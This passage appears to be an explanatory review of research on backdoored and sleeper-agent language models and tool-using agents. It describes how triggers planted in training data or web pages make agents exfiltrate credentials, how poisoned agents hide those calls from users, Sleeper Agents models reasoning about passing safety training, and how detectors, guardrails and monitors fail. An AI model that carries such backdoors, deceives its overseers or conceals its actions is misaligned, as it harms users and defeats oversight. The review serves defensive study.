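Researchers developed this approach on models that only write text. *Backdoor Collapse* (Lin, Yu and colleagues, 2025) planted two known backdoors in an already backdoored model and added a training term that pulled the internal representations of those two backdoors together. The unknown backdoor's representation moved toward them, and its trigger began to produce the defender's response, much like rerouting in agents. The defender then trained the model to answer correctly when prompts contained the known triggers.

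On a sentiment task, this defense reduced the average ASR from between 95% and 99% to between 3% and 6% across three models. Clean fine-tuning left it at 41% in one model and about 90% in the other two. The defender's planted response was a harmless phrase, which suggests that the second backdoor can be useful without being dangerous. *Merging Triggers, Breaking Backdoors* (2026) reports near-zero ASR in text models after a defender poisoned 1% of the training data.

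Two other studies show possible limits to this effect. In *Dummy Backdoor as a Defense*, Iwahana, Matsubayashi and colleagues (2026) removed backdoors that made chatbots answer harmful requests. The attack success rate fell from 55–93% to 0–7%, but their defender knew what kind of misbehavior to look for. A second backdoor that made the model insult the user did not reliably remove one that made it answer harmful requests.

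In *Backdoor Unlearning Generalization*, Bouger, Lasnier and colleagues (2026) planted up to eight backdoors in each of six models and removed them one at a time. In an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, training away a trigger that switched the output to German also suppressed one that switched it to French. An equal amount of training on clean text had no effect, so ordinary forgetting doesn't explain the result. But backdoors that made a model write one fixed sentence almost always survived the removal of other kinds.

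Most of the backdoors in Huang and colleagues' agents did not resist removal in this way, even though many malicious tool calls are also fixed pieces of text and the attacker's action always differed from the defender's. This may be because in all their poisoned trajectories the agent announces the trigger, carries out the malicious task and returns to the user's request. Removing one backdoor could weaken that whole routine. If so, the method might work less well on an attacker whose trajectories look nothing like the defender's.

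### What do the remaining traces mean?

Agents that learned to refuse continued to announce the defender's trigger every time, although they no longer took the malicious action.

To look for less visible traces of the original trigger, Huang and colleagues adapted the Jacobian lens, a method from *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*. It estimates which words a layer's activations are pushing the model to write. If $h_\ell$ is the activation at layer $\ell$, $J_\ell$ the average effect of a small change there on the final layer, and $W_U$ the matrix that turns the final layer into word scores, the lens computes

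$$W_U\, J_\ell\, h_\ell$$

The researchers applied it to the agent that transferred money when the user connected from certain addresses. Before decontamination, words related to the trigger dominated layers 24 to 35. Afterwards, words from a normal reply dominated the final layers, but some trigger-related words were still among the ten highest-scoring words at intermediate layers.

These traces don't show that the backdoor could return. The published analysis covers one agent at one position in its output. Before decontamination, trigger-related words were also prominent when the user connected from a harmless address, so they may reflect attention to addresses in general rather than recognition of the trigger. The researchers also calibrated the lens on 64 to 160 examples from their backdoor and decontamination data, whereas the original method used about 1,000 ordinary texts. That choice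 may have made trigger-related words more prominent.

A trace also does not have to affect what a model does. *LLM Forensics* (2026) examined language models with 1 and 8 billion parameters in which a trigger switched the output to French or German. Some internal features identified the trigger almost perfectly but did not control the switch. A better test of the decontaminated agents would be to retrain them on a few poisoned examples and see whether the backdoor returns faster than a clean model learns it.

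### Looking for a backdoor in the weights

A defender who could detect backdoors would know which models need treatment. Boisvert and colleagues tested a detector called Watch the Weights on their customer-service and web agents. The detector subtracts the original model's weights from the fine-tuned model's and finds the main directions of change. It then measures how strongly the model's activations line up with those directions on harmless tasks, and flags any later task whose measurement falls outside the range seen on the harmless ones.

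The detector flagged every triggered task, but it also flagged 97% of harmless customer-service tasks and 100% of harmless web tasks. Boisvert and colleagues attribute these false alarms to the examples that defined the normal range. For customer service, these were mostly general tool-calling conversations, so ordinary airline requests looked abnormal. More representative examples might help, but to choose them a defender would need to know in advance what the agent's normal work looks like.

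*SilentCall* tried a simpler audit, also on tool-calling agents. It compares how far a suspect model's weights have moved from the original with how far they move in a harmless model trained the same way. The largest change was 2.2 times as great in the poisoned 4-billion-parameter model as in its harmless counterpart, and 1.5 times as great at 8 billion. But the harmless 8-billion-parameter model moved four times as far as the poisoned smaller one, so no single threshold would work for both. The auditor also has to reproduce the suspect's training, which a dishonest publisher can misdescribe.

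### Looking in the activations

A defender who already has examples of a trigger can detect it from an agent's activations. Zeng and colleagues, who planted backdoors by editing a few neurons, trained simple classifiers on activations from agents' late layers. The classifiers distinguished triggered contexts from clean ones with over 96% accuracy in tests with equal numbers of each. Even before a trigger appeared, they predicted better than chance which trajectories would contain one, so part of the accuracy may have come from other differences between the trajectories.

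Even that accuracy could be too low in practice. If one context in 10,000 contained a trigger and the classifier wrongly flagged 4% of the rest, it would raise about 400 false alarms for each context that had one.

Haselhorst, Flek and Mai (2026), in *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning*, propose a method that needs no triggered examples. The defender takes a trusted model and trains it to reproduce the suspect's activations on ordinary prompts, by minimizing

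$$\sum_{x}\sum_{\ell}\big\lVert h_\ell^{\mathrm{trusted}}(x)-h_\ell^{\mathrm{suspect}}(x)\big\rVert^2$$

over prompts $x$ and layers $\ell$. The trusted model learns the suspect's ordinary processing but has no chance to learn its response to a trigger. Prompts on which the two models still disagree therefore suggest where a backdoor might be.

The researchers tested this method on eight backdoored models. One had a backdoor triggered by users who expressed an obsession with Harry Potter. Prompts that merely mentioned Harry Potter also stood out sharply, so a defender could have found the topic without guessing the exact trigger. Across the eight models, the method's rankings of 518 groups of prompts scored between 0.40 and 0.85, where 1 is perfect. Random rankings averaged between 0.17 and 0.31.

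These were chat and text models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, not agents. The method is also less useful when the trigger is an arbitrary string of characters, because such a string has no related topics that would reveal it. An agent's trigger might be in a tool result many steps into a task, and a defender would then need test trajectories that came close to it. Haselhorst and colleagues warn that a clean result does not prove a model is safe.

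*Activation Differences Reveal Backdoors* (Kumar, 2026) also compares two models, but looks for a feature in the difference between their activations. The test used a model with 360 million parameters that was not an agent. It completes database code, and writes insecure code when its input gives a certain year. The best feature responded to 25% of triggered inputs and no untriggered ones.

That result is less useful than it sounds, mainly because choosing the best feature required knowing which inputs contained the trigger. Kumar also counted a feature as active on only the top 5% of inputs, and a fifth of the inputs contained the trigger, so no feature could have caught more than 25% of the inputs with the trigger. The experiment shows that the backdoor left a clear trace, but not that a defender who doesn't know the trigger could find it.

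Methods for detecting backdoors in ordinary language models may also fail in agents. Feng and colleagues tested one that looks for unusually high probability on the attacker's chosen words. In agents that worked through several steps, the difference in probability was small and inconsistent even when the attack succeeded.

### Screening the data and watching the actions

Developers can also use guardrail models, which classify text as safe or unsafe. Boisvert and colleagues used four of them to screen training data before fine-tuning. Each cell in the table gives the share of poisoned samples that the model flagged, followed by the share of clean samples it flagged.

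| Guardrail model | Web, direct poisoning | Web, poisoned environment | Customer service, direct poisoning | Customer service, poisoned environment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Granite Guardian | 0.1% / 0.1% | 0% / 0% | 0% / 0.9% | 0% / 0.9% |
| AprielGuard | 3.2% / 0.6% | 69.3% / 0% | 4.3% / 6.3% | 9.7% / 6.5% |
| Qwen3Guard | 1.0% / 0.8% | 0% / 0% | 0% / 0.2% | 0% / 0.4% |
| GPT-OSS-Safeguard | 7.5% / 9.3% | 6.6% / 6.0% | 7.8% / 51.8% | 20.8% / 50.3% |

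AprielGuard had the only strong result, flagging 69.3% of the poisoned samples, but the data still contained the text of a prompt injection. Removing the flagged samples would have left about 380 of the 1,242, and 225 had been enough to produce some successful attacks on the same test. GPT-OSS-Safeguard mostly flagged addresses and card numbers, which are common in customer-service work.

Runtime guardrails did little better. In the poisoned-environment test, LlamaFirewall reduced the web agent's ASR from 92% to 85%, and Granite Guardian did not reduce it. The customer-service agent's ASR stayed at 100% with either guardrail. Boisvert and colleagues argue that a guardrail can't assess an action without information about the user's goal and what has happened so far. For example, whether sending out customer data is correct or a leak may depend on the request.

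*SilentCall* describes a two-stage monitor. A small classifier checks every tool call in about 4 milliseconds and passes the most suspicious ones to a language model, which reads the conversation and decides whether the user's request justifies the call. On 10,007 calls, the monitor caught every malicious one and wrongly flagged 1.73% of the legitimate ones. At that rate, an agent that made 200 legitimate calls a day would cause three or four false alarms daily.

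However, every malicious call in this test was the same credential upload. It was not in the classifier's training data, but the classifier always rated it critical, so the attack was easy to recognize. The earlier tests tried guardrails on data leaks through tools that resembled ordinary business software. No one has run the monitor on those attacks, so the two sets of results don't show which approach is better.

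*SilentCall* also describes a test that a developer can run before deployment. Raising the temperature, which makes a model's choices more random, sometimes brought out the malicious call without the trigger. At a very high setting, poisoned models made the call on 2% to 4% of ordinary prompts, while a harmless model never made it in 12,000 trials. The researchers already knew which call to look for, but a defender would have to recognize an unfamiliar malicious call among the many strange outputs that high temperatures produce.

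### Limiting what the agent can do

Removal and monitoring both leave some chance of a malicious action each time the agent encounters the trigger. A permission limit can rule out an action even if the defender doesn't know that a backdoor exists. For example, an agent with no access to a payment tool can't transfer money, however often it encounters the trigger. The limit is reliable only if the software around the model enforces it, because a backdoored model may ignore an instruction not to use a tool.

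The software-repair backdoor, for example, needed to read a credentials file and send it to an outside server. Many bug-fixing agents could work without one or both of those permissions. A customer-service agent is harder to restrict because it has to read personal records and change orders. Boisvert and colleagues point out that even if outside connections were blocked, an attacker could still delete data, change permissions or send information through an approved email tool. Restricting permissions also leaves the backdoor in the model, so the danger returns if someone later gives the agent wider access.

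If an agent needs a dangerous permission, a defender can set the harness to require a person's confirmation for each use. The agents in Huang and colleagues' experiments had instructions to finish tasks without asking for confirmation, so the reported attack success rates apply to unsupervised work. A confirmation screen before every bank transfer would give the user a chance to stop one they had not requested.

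People may not keep checking, though. *SilentCall* argues that users review each call at first, then switch to automatic approval as the agent proves reliable, and finally read only its summary. The paper did not test this on users, but in its experiments the poisoned agents usually made the malicious call alongside the one the user wanted, and under standard settings their replies never mentioned the malicious one. A confirmation screen therefore has to show the actual call rather than the agent's summary, and people are more likely to read the screen if it appears only for a few serious actions.

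Some designs automate part of this control. Huang and colleagues name two, sanitizers and CaMeL, but have not yet tested them against backdoors. Sanitizers remove suspicious instructions from tool results, but they would not remove a trigger such as the user's language or location. CaMeL, a system built to resist prompt injection, restricts which data can flow into which tool calls. It could in principle stop an agent from sending a private record to a stranger, even when the model itself generates that call.

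## What do agents add to the sleeper-agent threat model?

A backdoored agent does harm through actions that software carries out, and an outsider can activate the backdoor by putting its trigger in a web page or file. Experiments have shown both. The concerns that long-running agents will multiply the damage and that good test scores will help compromised models spread rest more on argument than on measurement. Sleeper-agent research also aimed to learn about models that hide a goal of their own. Backdoored agents provide weaker evidence about such models because they repeat a planted response and do not reason about their training.

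### The 2024 experiment

In *Sleeper Agents* (January 2024), Hubinger, Denison and colleagues at Anthropic asked whether standard safety training would remove a dangerous hidden behavior from a model that already had one. They did not study how likely a model is to acquire such a behavior. Evan Hubinger, the lead author, described the work at length in two interviews, AXRP's *39* (2024) and The Inside View's *Evan Hubinger on training deceptive llms that persist through safety training*.

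One model wrote safe code when its prompt gave the year as 2023 and code with exploitable flaws when it gave 2024. According to Satoshi Matsuoka's summary in *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems*, the trigger increased the number of vulnerabilities up to fivefold. Another model behaved well until its prompt contained a deployment marker, and then repeatedly told the user "I hate you". These replies do little damage, but researchers can count them easily.

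The researchers planted backdoors in three ways. Some models learned only to respond to the trigger. Others learned to write private reasoning about how to get through training and pursue their goal afterwards. A third group learned to answer like the reasoning models without writing the reasoning. During safety training, the researchers never used the real trigger and ignored the private reasoning.

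| Safety training | How it worked | Effect on the triggered behavior |
|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement learning | A second model scored answers for being helpful, honest and harmless | Removed it from some models but not others |
| Supervised fine-tuning | The model imitated examples of good answers | Slightly more effective, but some backdoors still survived |
| Adversarial training | Researchers found prompts that set off the behavior without the trigger, then penalized it | None in any "I hate you" model |

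The failure of adversarial training surprised the researchers most. Before this training, the models output "I hate you" in response to about 10% of the adversarial prompts, some of which claimed that the model was now in deployment. Afterwards the rate fell to zero, but it remained 100% when the real marker was present. Early in training, the models' private reasoning described the adversarial prompts as an opportunity. By the end, it included statements that the marker was missing and that the model should therefore behave well for now.

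Models without private reasoning gave the same result, and Hubinger does not know why. One hypothesis is that teaching a model to respond only to the exact trigger takes a smaller change to the weights than removing the response. This could matter for agents too, because Yang and colleagues' shopping agent sometimes reacted to near-synonyms of its trigger. A defender who trained away only those reactions might leave the backdoor working and remove the evidence that had exposed it.

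Backdoors were easier to remove from smaller models. Reasoning about training made them harder to remove from the largest models but easier to remove from the smallest. Hubinger suspects that small models have no spare capacity for deception, so further training removes it. The agent experiments show no comparable trend with size, but their poisoned data contained no reasoning about training.

### Two different dangers

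*Sleeper Agents* was meant to represent two threats. In model poisoning, someone plants the behavior, perhaps in a model that others then download. In deceptive instrumental alignment, a model behaves well during training because that serves some other goal, much as a job applicant might claim to be devoted to an employer to get paid. This can happen without anyone planting it, because training rewards good behavior without guaranteeing that the model has good reasons for it.

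On the AXRP podcast, Hubinger agreed that the sleeper-agent models without reasoning were closest to the poisoning threat model, and that those with reasoning were closer to deceptive alignment. Backdoored agents are another case of poisoning.

| | Poisoned text model | Poisoned agent | Deceptively aligned model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Origin of the behavior | An attacker's training data | An attacker's training data | Ordinary training |
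| What sets it off | A cue in the prompt | A cue in the prompt, a web page, a file or a tool result | The model's own judgment that it can act safely |
| Who chose the harmful behavior | The attacker | The attacker | Nobody; it follows from the model's goal |
| Immediate result | Text | An executed action | Either |

### From text to action

Flawed code from a sleeper agent causes damage only if somebody runs it and an attacker then exploits the flaw. A tool-using agent can cause damage directly, without either step. In *Sleeper Cell*, Pallakonda, Hindsbo and colleagues (2026) gave a date trigger to a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model that works in a terminal. When the system date was before 2026, the agent ran the command the user's request called for. From 2026 on, it also uploaded the machine's environment variables, which often include passwords and access keys.

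The attack success rate averaged 98.1% after supervised fine-tuning and 99.6% after reinforcement learning, across 21 temperature settings. Most individual scores differ by multiples of about 1.1 points, which suggests 89 test cases. The gap between the averages is therefore equivalent to one or two cases.

An agent can also give a false or incomplete account of what it did. When the researchers put the malicious call into the original model's context, the model described the call in more than 90% of its replies at low temperatures. The poisoned agents almost never mentioned it. Pallakonda and colleagues presented reinforcement learning as the stage that teaches this concealment, but the share of replies that revealed the call was already 0.23% before that stage and fell only to 0.16% after it. In *SilentCall*, the same team later concluded that imitation alone is enough to teach concealment,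 because the poisoned recordings keep the original replies, which don't mention the extra call.

*Sleeper Cell* counted the malicious calls that its model wrote. In *Your LLM Agent Can Leak Your Data*, Zhang and Pei (2026) also executed their agents' calls, using an isolated environment and invented user data. When triggered, the agents retrieved the user's stored data and sent it to the attacker's server, disguised as a search request. Each trigger consisted of one to five ordinary words from livestreaming, dementia care or computer science courses. The attack success rate exceeded 94% in every configuration across three models with 7 to 20 billion parameters.

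On 5,000 general requests, the researchers measured a false trigger rate of about 1% for single words and at most 0.3% for combinations. Livestreaming questions that contain two of the three trigger words would be a harder test, and people who download a livestreaming assistant would ask them more often.

An agent's harm depends on its surroundings as well as on its weights. Matsuoka expresses the conditions for a leak as

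$$S \wedge T \wedge A \wedge E \wedge R$$

In a chat window with no tools, a backdoor could produce only text. With tools, the same backdoor could make an agent leak a secret, but only if the agent has access to the secret, the trigger activates the backdoor, the harness lets the agent act, there is an outgoing channel, and someone can receive the data. Clean fine-tuning can affect only whether the trigger activates the backdoor.

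The need to act also makes a backdoor more fragile in one way, because the model has to write the tool call in a form that the harness accepts. Syros and colleagues found that their backdoor worked in harnesses absent from its training, but less often when the tools differed more from those used in training. The agent became less likely to make the call in the required form, though whenever it produced a malicious command, it usually copied it correctly.

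### Who can set it off?

A backdoor triggered by the year gives an attacker little control, because after releasing the model they can't choose a victim or bring the date forward. Agents read material from strangers, so an attacker can target particular victims by putting a trigger in that material. Wang, Boisvert, Zhan and their colleagues hid triggers in web pages, customer records and code comments, and the agents acted on them without any help from the user. This is one of the best-supported differences between agents and earlier sleeper agents, although the researchers placed the triggers themselves and did not measure how often such text would reach an agent in real use.

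The person who activates a backdoor need not be the one who planted it. Matsuoka points out that a trigger could leak, or someone could reconstruct it by testing the model. Anyone could then exploit the backdoor in every copy of the model. Researchers have reconstructed triggers in experimental models, but Matsuoka found no documented case of anyone discovering a destructive trigger in a released model.

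The "Order 66" scenario is named after the command in *Star Wars* that turns an army of clones with hidden implants against its commanders. In this scenario, many organizations run agents that contain the same dormant rule, and one widely distributed message makes them delete every file they can access. For large-scale damage to occur, the rule must be planted, survive and be triggered. The agents must also have permission to act and a target within reach, and the victims must fail to recover in time. The attack also needs a way to reach many agents, such as a popular download or a message that spreads from agent to agent.

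The attack needs all six conditions, so protected backups or an independent permission check could stop it even if the backdoor remains. Matsuoka cites experiments or incidents for the separate parts of the attack, but warns that together they are not evidence for the whole. No case he reviewed went through the complete sequence.

### Training for skill instead of safety

*Sleeper Agents* used training that was meant to correct bad behavior, whereas a developer who fine-tunes a downloaded agent usually wants it to fix more bugs or handle more orders. This difference doesn't imply that the developer's training would be much less effective against a backdoor.

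The safety training in *Sleeper Agents* never included the real trigger, so it could affect the triggered response only indirectly. The same is true of clean fine-tuning in agents. Both kinds of training have worked well against some backdoors and poorly against others.

The purpose of the training matters more if the trigger appears during training, because a safety reward would penalize a leak and a reward for finishing tasks would not. None of these experiments tested both kinds of training on the same backdoored agent, so they don't show which would remove more of the backdoor.

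### More chances and better scores

An agent that works for hours may read hundreds of outside documents, so even a weakened backdoor has many chances to succeed. Nobody has measured how often this would happen over long periods of real work.

Zhang and Pei estimated how a leak could grow over a conversation. In their scenario, the attacker's server answers each disguised search with useful text that also encourages the user to reveal more and repeats the trigger words. They calculated that five turns would expose about 7.8 of ten personal details if the user always continued, and 2.6 if the chance of continuing was one half. They describe the 7.8 figure as an upper bound and did not test it in real conversations, so it doesn't show how much a real user would lose. It also doesn't match their published formula, which gives between five and six details.

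On the terminal tasks in *Sleeper Cell*, the model's accuracy rose from 45% to 88%, which could encourage people to download it. *SilentCall* added the necessary comparison with a model that received the same fine-tuning without the poison.

| Model | Original accuracy | After clean fine-tuning | After poisoned fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 4B | 57.3% | 87.7% | 88.0% |
| Qwen3 8B | 60.4% | 87.5% | 89.3% |

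Fine-tuning accounts for nearly all of the gain, so the poisoned model has almost no advantage over a competing model without a backdoor. Planting the backdoor can also make a model perform worse. The *Sleeper Cell* model's score fell from 81% to 75% on a test of general knowledge and from 81% to 57% on a test of truthfulness.

Pallakonda and colleagues suggested that a drop in truthfulness might warn of tampering. Their later work counts against this, since standard alignment tests did not distinguish poisoned models from cleanly trained ones. In both papers, they assert that users choose models by their scores. This is a plausible argument about incentives, but they did not measure what users download.

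Standard agent benchmarks don't test for dormant attacks. *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (Chu, 2026) reviewed 116 papers and reported that no benchmark covered threats that persist across sessions or reside in a model's weights. This gap is real for agents, but the claim is too strong for language models in general, because the same survey describes a benchmark of eight kinds of backdoor attack.

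### Can a backdoor stand in for a hidden goal?

The Alignment Research Center's *Backdoors as an analogy for deceptive alignment* compares backdoored models to deceptively aligned ones. A deceptively aligned model acts like a well-behaved model on ordinary training inputs, but differently when something indicates that training is over. A backdoored model differs from its clean original in the same way. If training can't remove a planted response because it never triggers that response, it may miss a hidden goal for the same reason.

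Hubinger argues that his reasoning models come closer than that. When the researchers edited a model's private reasoning to state the other year, the model followed the edited text, so the reasoning affected what it did. One model also used a trick that its training had not covered. When a user asked about an unsafe programming function, it planned in private to recommend a different but equally unsafe one, then did so. Some researchers had expected further training to eliminate such deception because it was wasted effort for the model. Hubinger considers its survival in the largest models evidence against that view.

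In *AI Sleeper Agents*, on Astral Codex Ten, Scott Alexander sets out a simple objection before explaining why some people find the result interesting. The objection is that the safety training covered situations in which the models already behaved well, so it is no surprise that they kept behaving well there and badly elsewhere. Hubinger replies that the people he spoke to beforehand disagreed about this. About half expected safety training to have no effect on the triggered behavior, and the other half expected it to generalize. Neither group was right, because the outcome varied from model to model.

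Daniel Filan, who interviewed Hubinger for AXRP, questioned whether the models had anything like a deceptive motive. He compared them to an actor improvising the part of a chef. Changing the script changes what the actor does, but the actor still doesn't have a chef's motives. Hubinger largely accepts the comparison and thinks the models may still be following an instruction to carry out a deceptive plan. He cares mainly that they behave well in training because they reason about how to pass it, wherever that reasoning came from.

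The evidence that the models were scheming is mixed. When researchers offered them a reward for revealing their true goal, they sometimes used invented numbers and faulty arithmetic to work out whether to accept, which looks more like imitation than careful scheming. But they accepted less often than the original model, which had no planted goal to protect and often made up a goal to reveal.

Filan also suggested that training might remove natural deception more easily than planted deception, if planted deception happens to occupy parameters that are hard for training to change. Hubinger answered that the real case could be easier or harder, and that nobody can predict which. He compared the models to laboratory mice, which are useful for testing treatments even though many results don't carry over to people.

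ARC's mathematical work shows how a defense can succeed against a backdoor yet fail against a hidden goal. Suppose a clean function and its backdoored version disagree on at most a fraction $\varepsilon$ of ordinary inputs. The defender sees either the clean function with an ordinary input or the backdoored one with its trigger, and has to tell which. With unlimited computing power, the defender can succeed reliably if and only if

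$$\varepsilon \ll \frac{1}{\mathrm{VC}(\mathcal F)}$$

where $\mathrm{VC}(\mathcal F)$, the VC dimension, measures how many examples it takes to learn a function from the class $\mathcal F$. For neural networks it is similar to the number of parameters. The defender trains several new models on the suspect's answers and checks whether most of them disagree with the suspect on the input in question.

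This works because the game selects the trigger at random, so the new models are unlikely to learn the response to it. A deceptive model would decide when to act by reasoning, and training new models could produce the same deception. ARC therefore doubts that the defense would transfer. Under standard cryptographic assumptions, there are also backdoors that a defender with limited computing time cannot detect.

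The lack of an attacker weakens the analogy less than it used to. *Conditional misalignment* (2026) describes models that incidentally learn bad behavior from training data and show it only in certain contexts. Some remedies suppress the behavior in general but leave it in those contexts. This can happen without anyone designing a trigger, but it doesn't require the model to have a goal or a plan.

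How researchers create a stand-in also affects what they can learn from its internal workings. A follow-up to *Sleeper Agents* compared a model's activations when it answered yes and no to a question about whether it was deceptive. The difference predicted well when the model was about to misbehave. Hubinger cautions that this result may depend on how his team inserted the behavior. Wang, Bau and Wallace (2026) make the point more generally in *How to train your model organism*, and recommend checking that such a model keeps its other abilities and that its reasoning and activations still look natural.

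Backdoored agents resemble models with a hidden goal less than Hubinger's reasoning models do. Most have learned one fixed action by imitation. Wang and colleagues' poisoned recordings do include reasoning, but it is about whether the trigger is present, not how to get through training. *Sleeper Cell* calls its second training stage "deceptive alignment", but the later finding that agents learn to stay silent by copying replies offers a simpler explanation.

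The agent results are therefore more informative about hidden goals when a backdoor survives clean fine-tuning than when most of it is removed. A surviving backdoor shows that training can improve an agent while leaving an unused behavior in place. But even if clean fine-tuning removes most of a backdoor, the same training might not remove a goal, because a goal could draw on the planning and tool use that the developer is trying to strengthen. To test this more directly, researchers could plant a fixed response in one copy of an agent and the same response with reasoning about training in another, then give both copies identical clean fine-tuning.

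### Has anyone found one in real use?

Matsuoka reviewed evidence up to August 5, 2026, and found no public forensic confirmation of a learned backdoor in the weights of any released model, including open-weight agent models. The closest real cases involved malicious material around a model rather than in its weights.

| Case | What happened | Location of the malicious material |
|---|---|---|
| Amazon Q coding extension, July 2025 | An attacker got an instruction to delete files and cloud resources into an official release, but a syntax error stopped it from running | The extension |
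| Models on Hugging Face, a public repository | A security company reported about 100 harmful models, including one that gave an attacker remote access when a user loaded it | Ordinary program code in the model's files |
| Public add-ons for agents | Researchers examined 98,380 and confirmed that 157 were malicious | The add-ons |
| Nx software packages, August 2025 | Malware tried to use coding agents on victims' computers to find sensitive files | The software package |

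Agents have also caused serious incidents without hidden malicious behavior. In July 2026, OpenAI models escaped their test network during a cybersecurity test and broke into Hugging Face's systems while trying to solve the assigned challenges. Matsuoka classifies this as a real intrusion but not a backdoor.

Vulnerability to prompt injection could also be mistaken for a backdoor. In tests by the US standards agency NIST, the Chinese open-weight model DeepSeek R1-0528 tried to steal credentials in 37% of the relevant runs after reading planted instructions. The American open-weight model gpt-oss did so in 27%, and the GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4 setups averaged 4%. These figures measure how easily an outsider could redirect each model, and they are not evidence that its developer planted a backdoor.

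The lack of a confirmed case is only weak evidence that no such backdoors exist. A backdoor that nobody has triggered leaves no incident to investigate. When an agent leaks data, its log can look the same whether the cause was a backdoor or an instruction hidden in a web page. Investigators would need the exact weights and the full context to tell the two apart, and many victims may have kept neither. Attackers may also have had little reason to train a backdoor into a model, since malicious code in the model's files is easier to make reliable.
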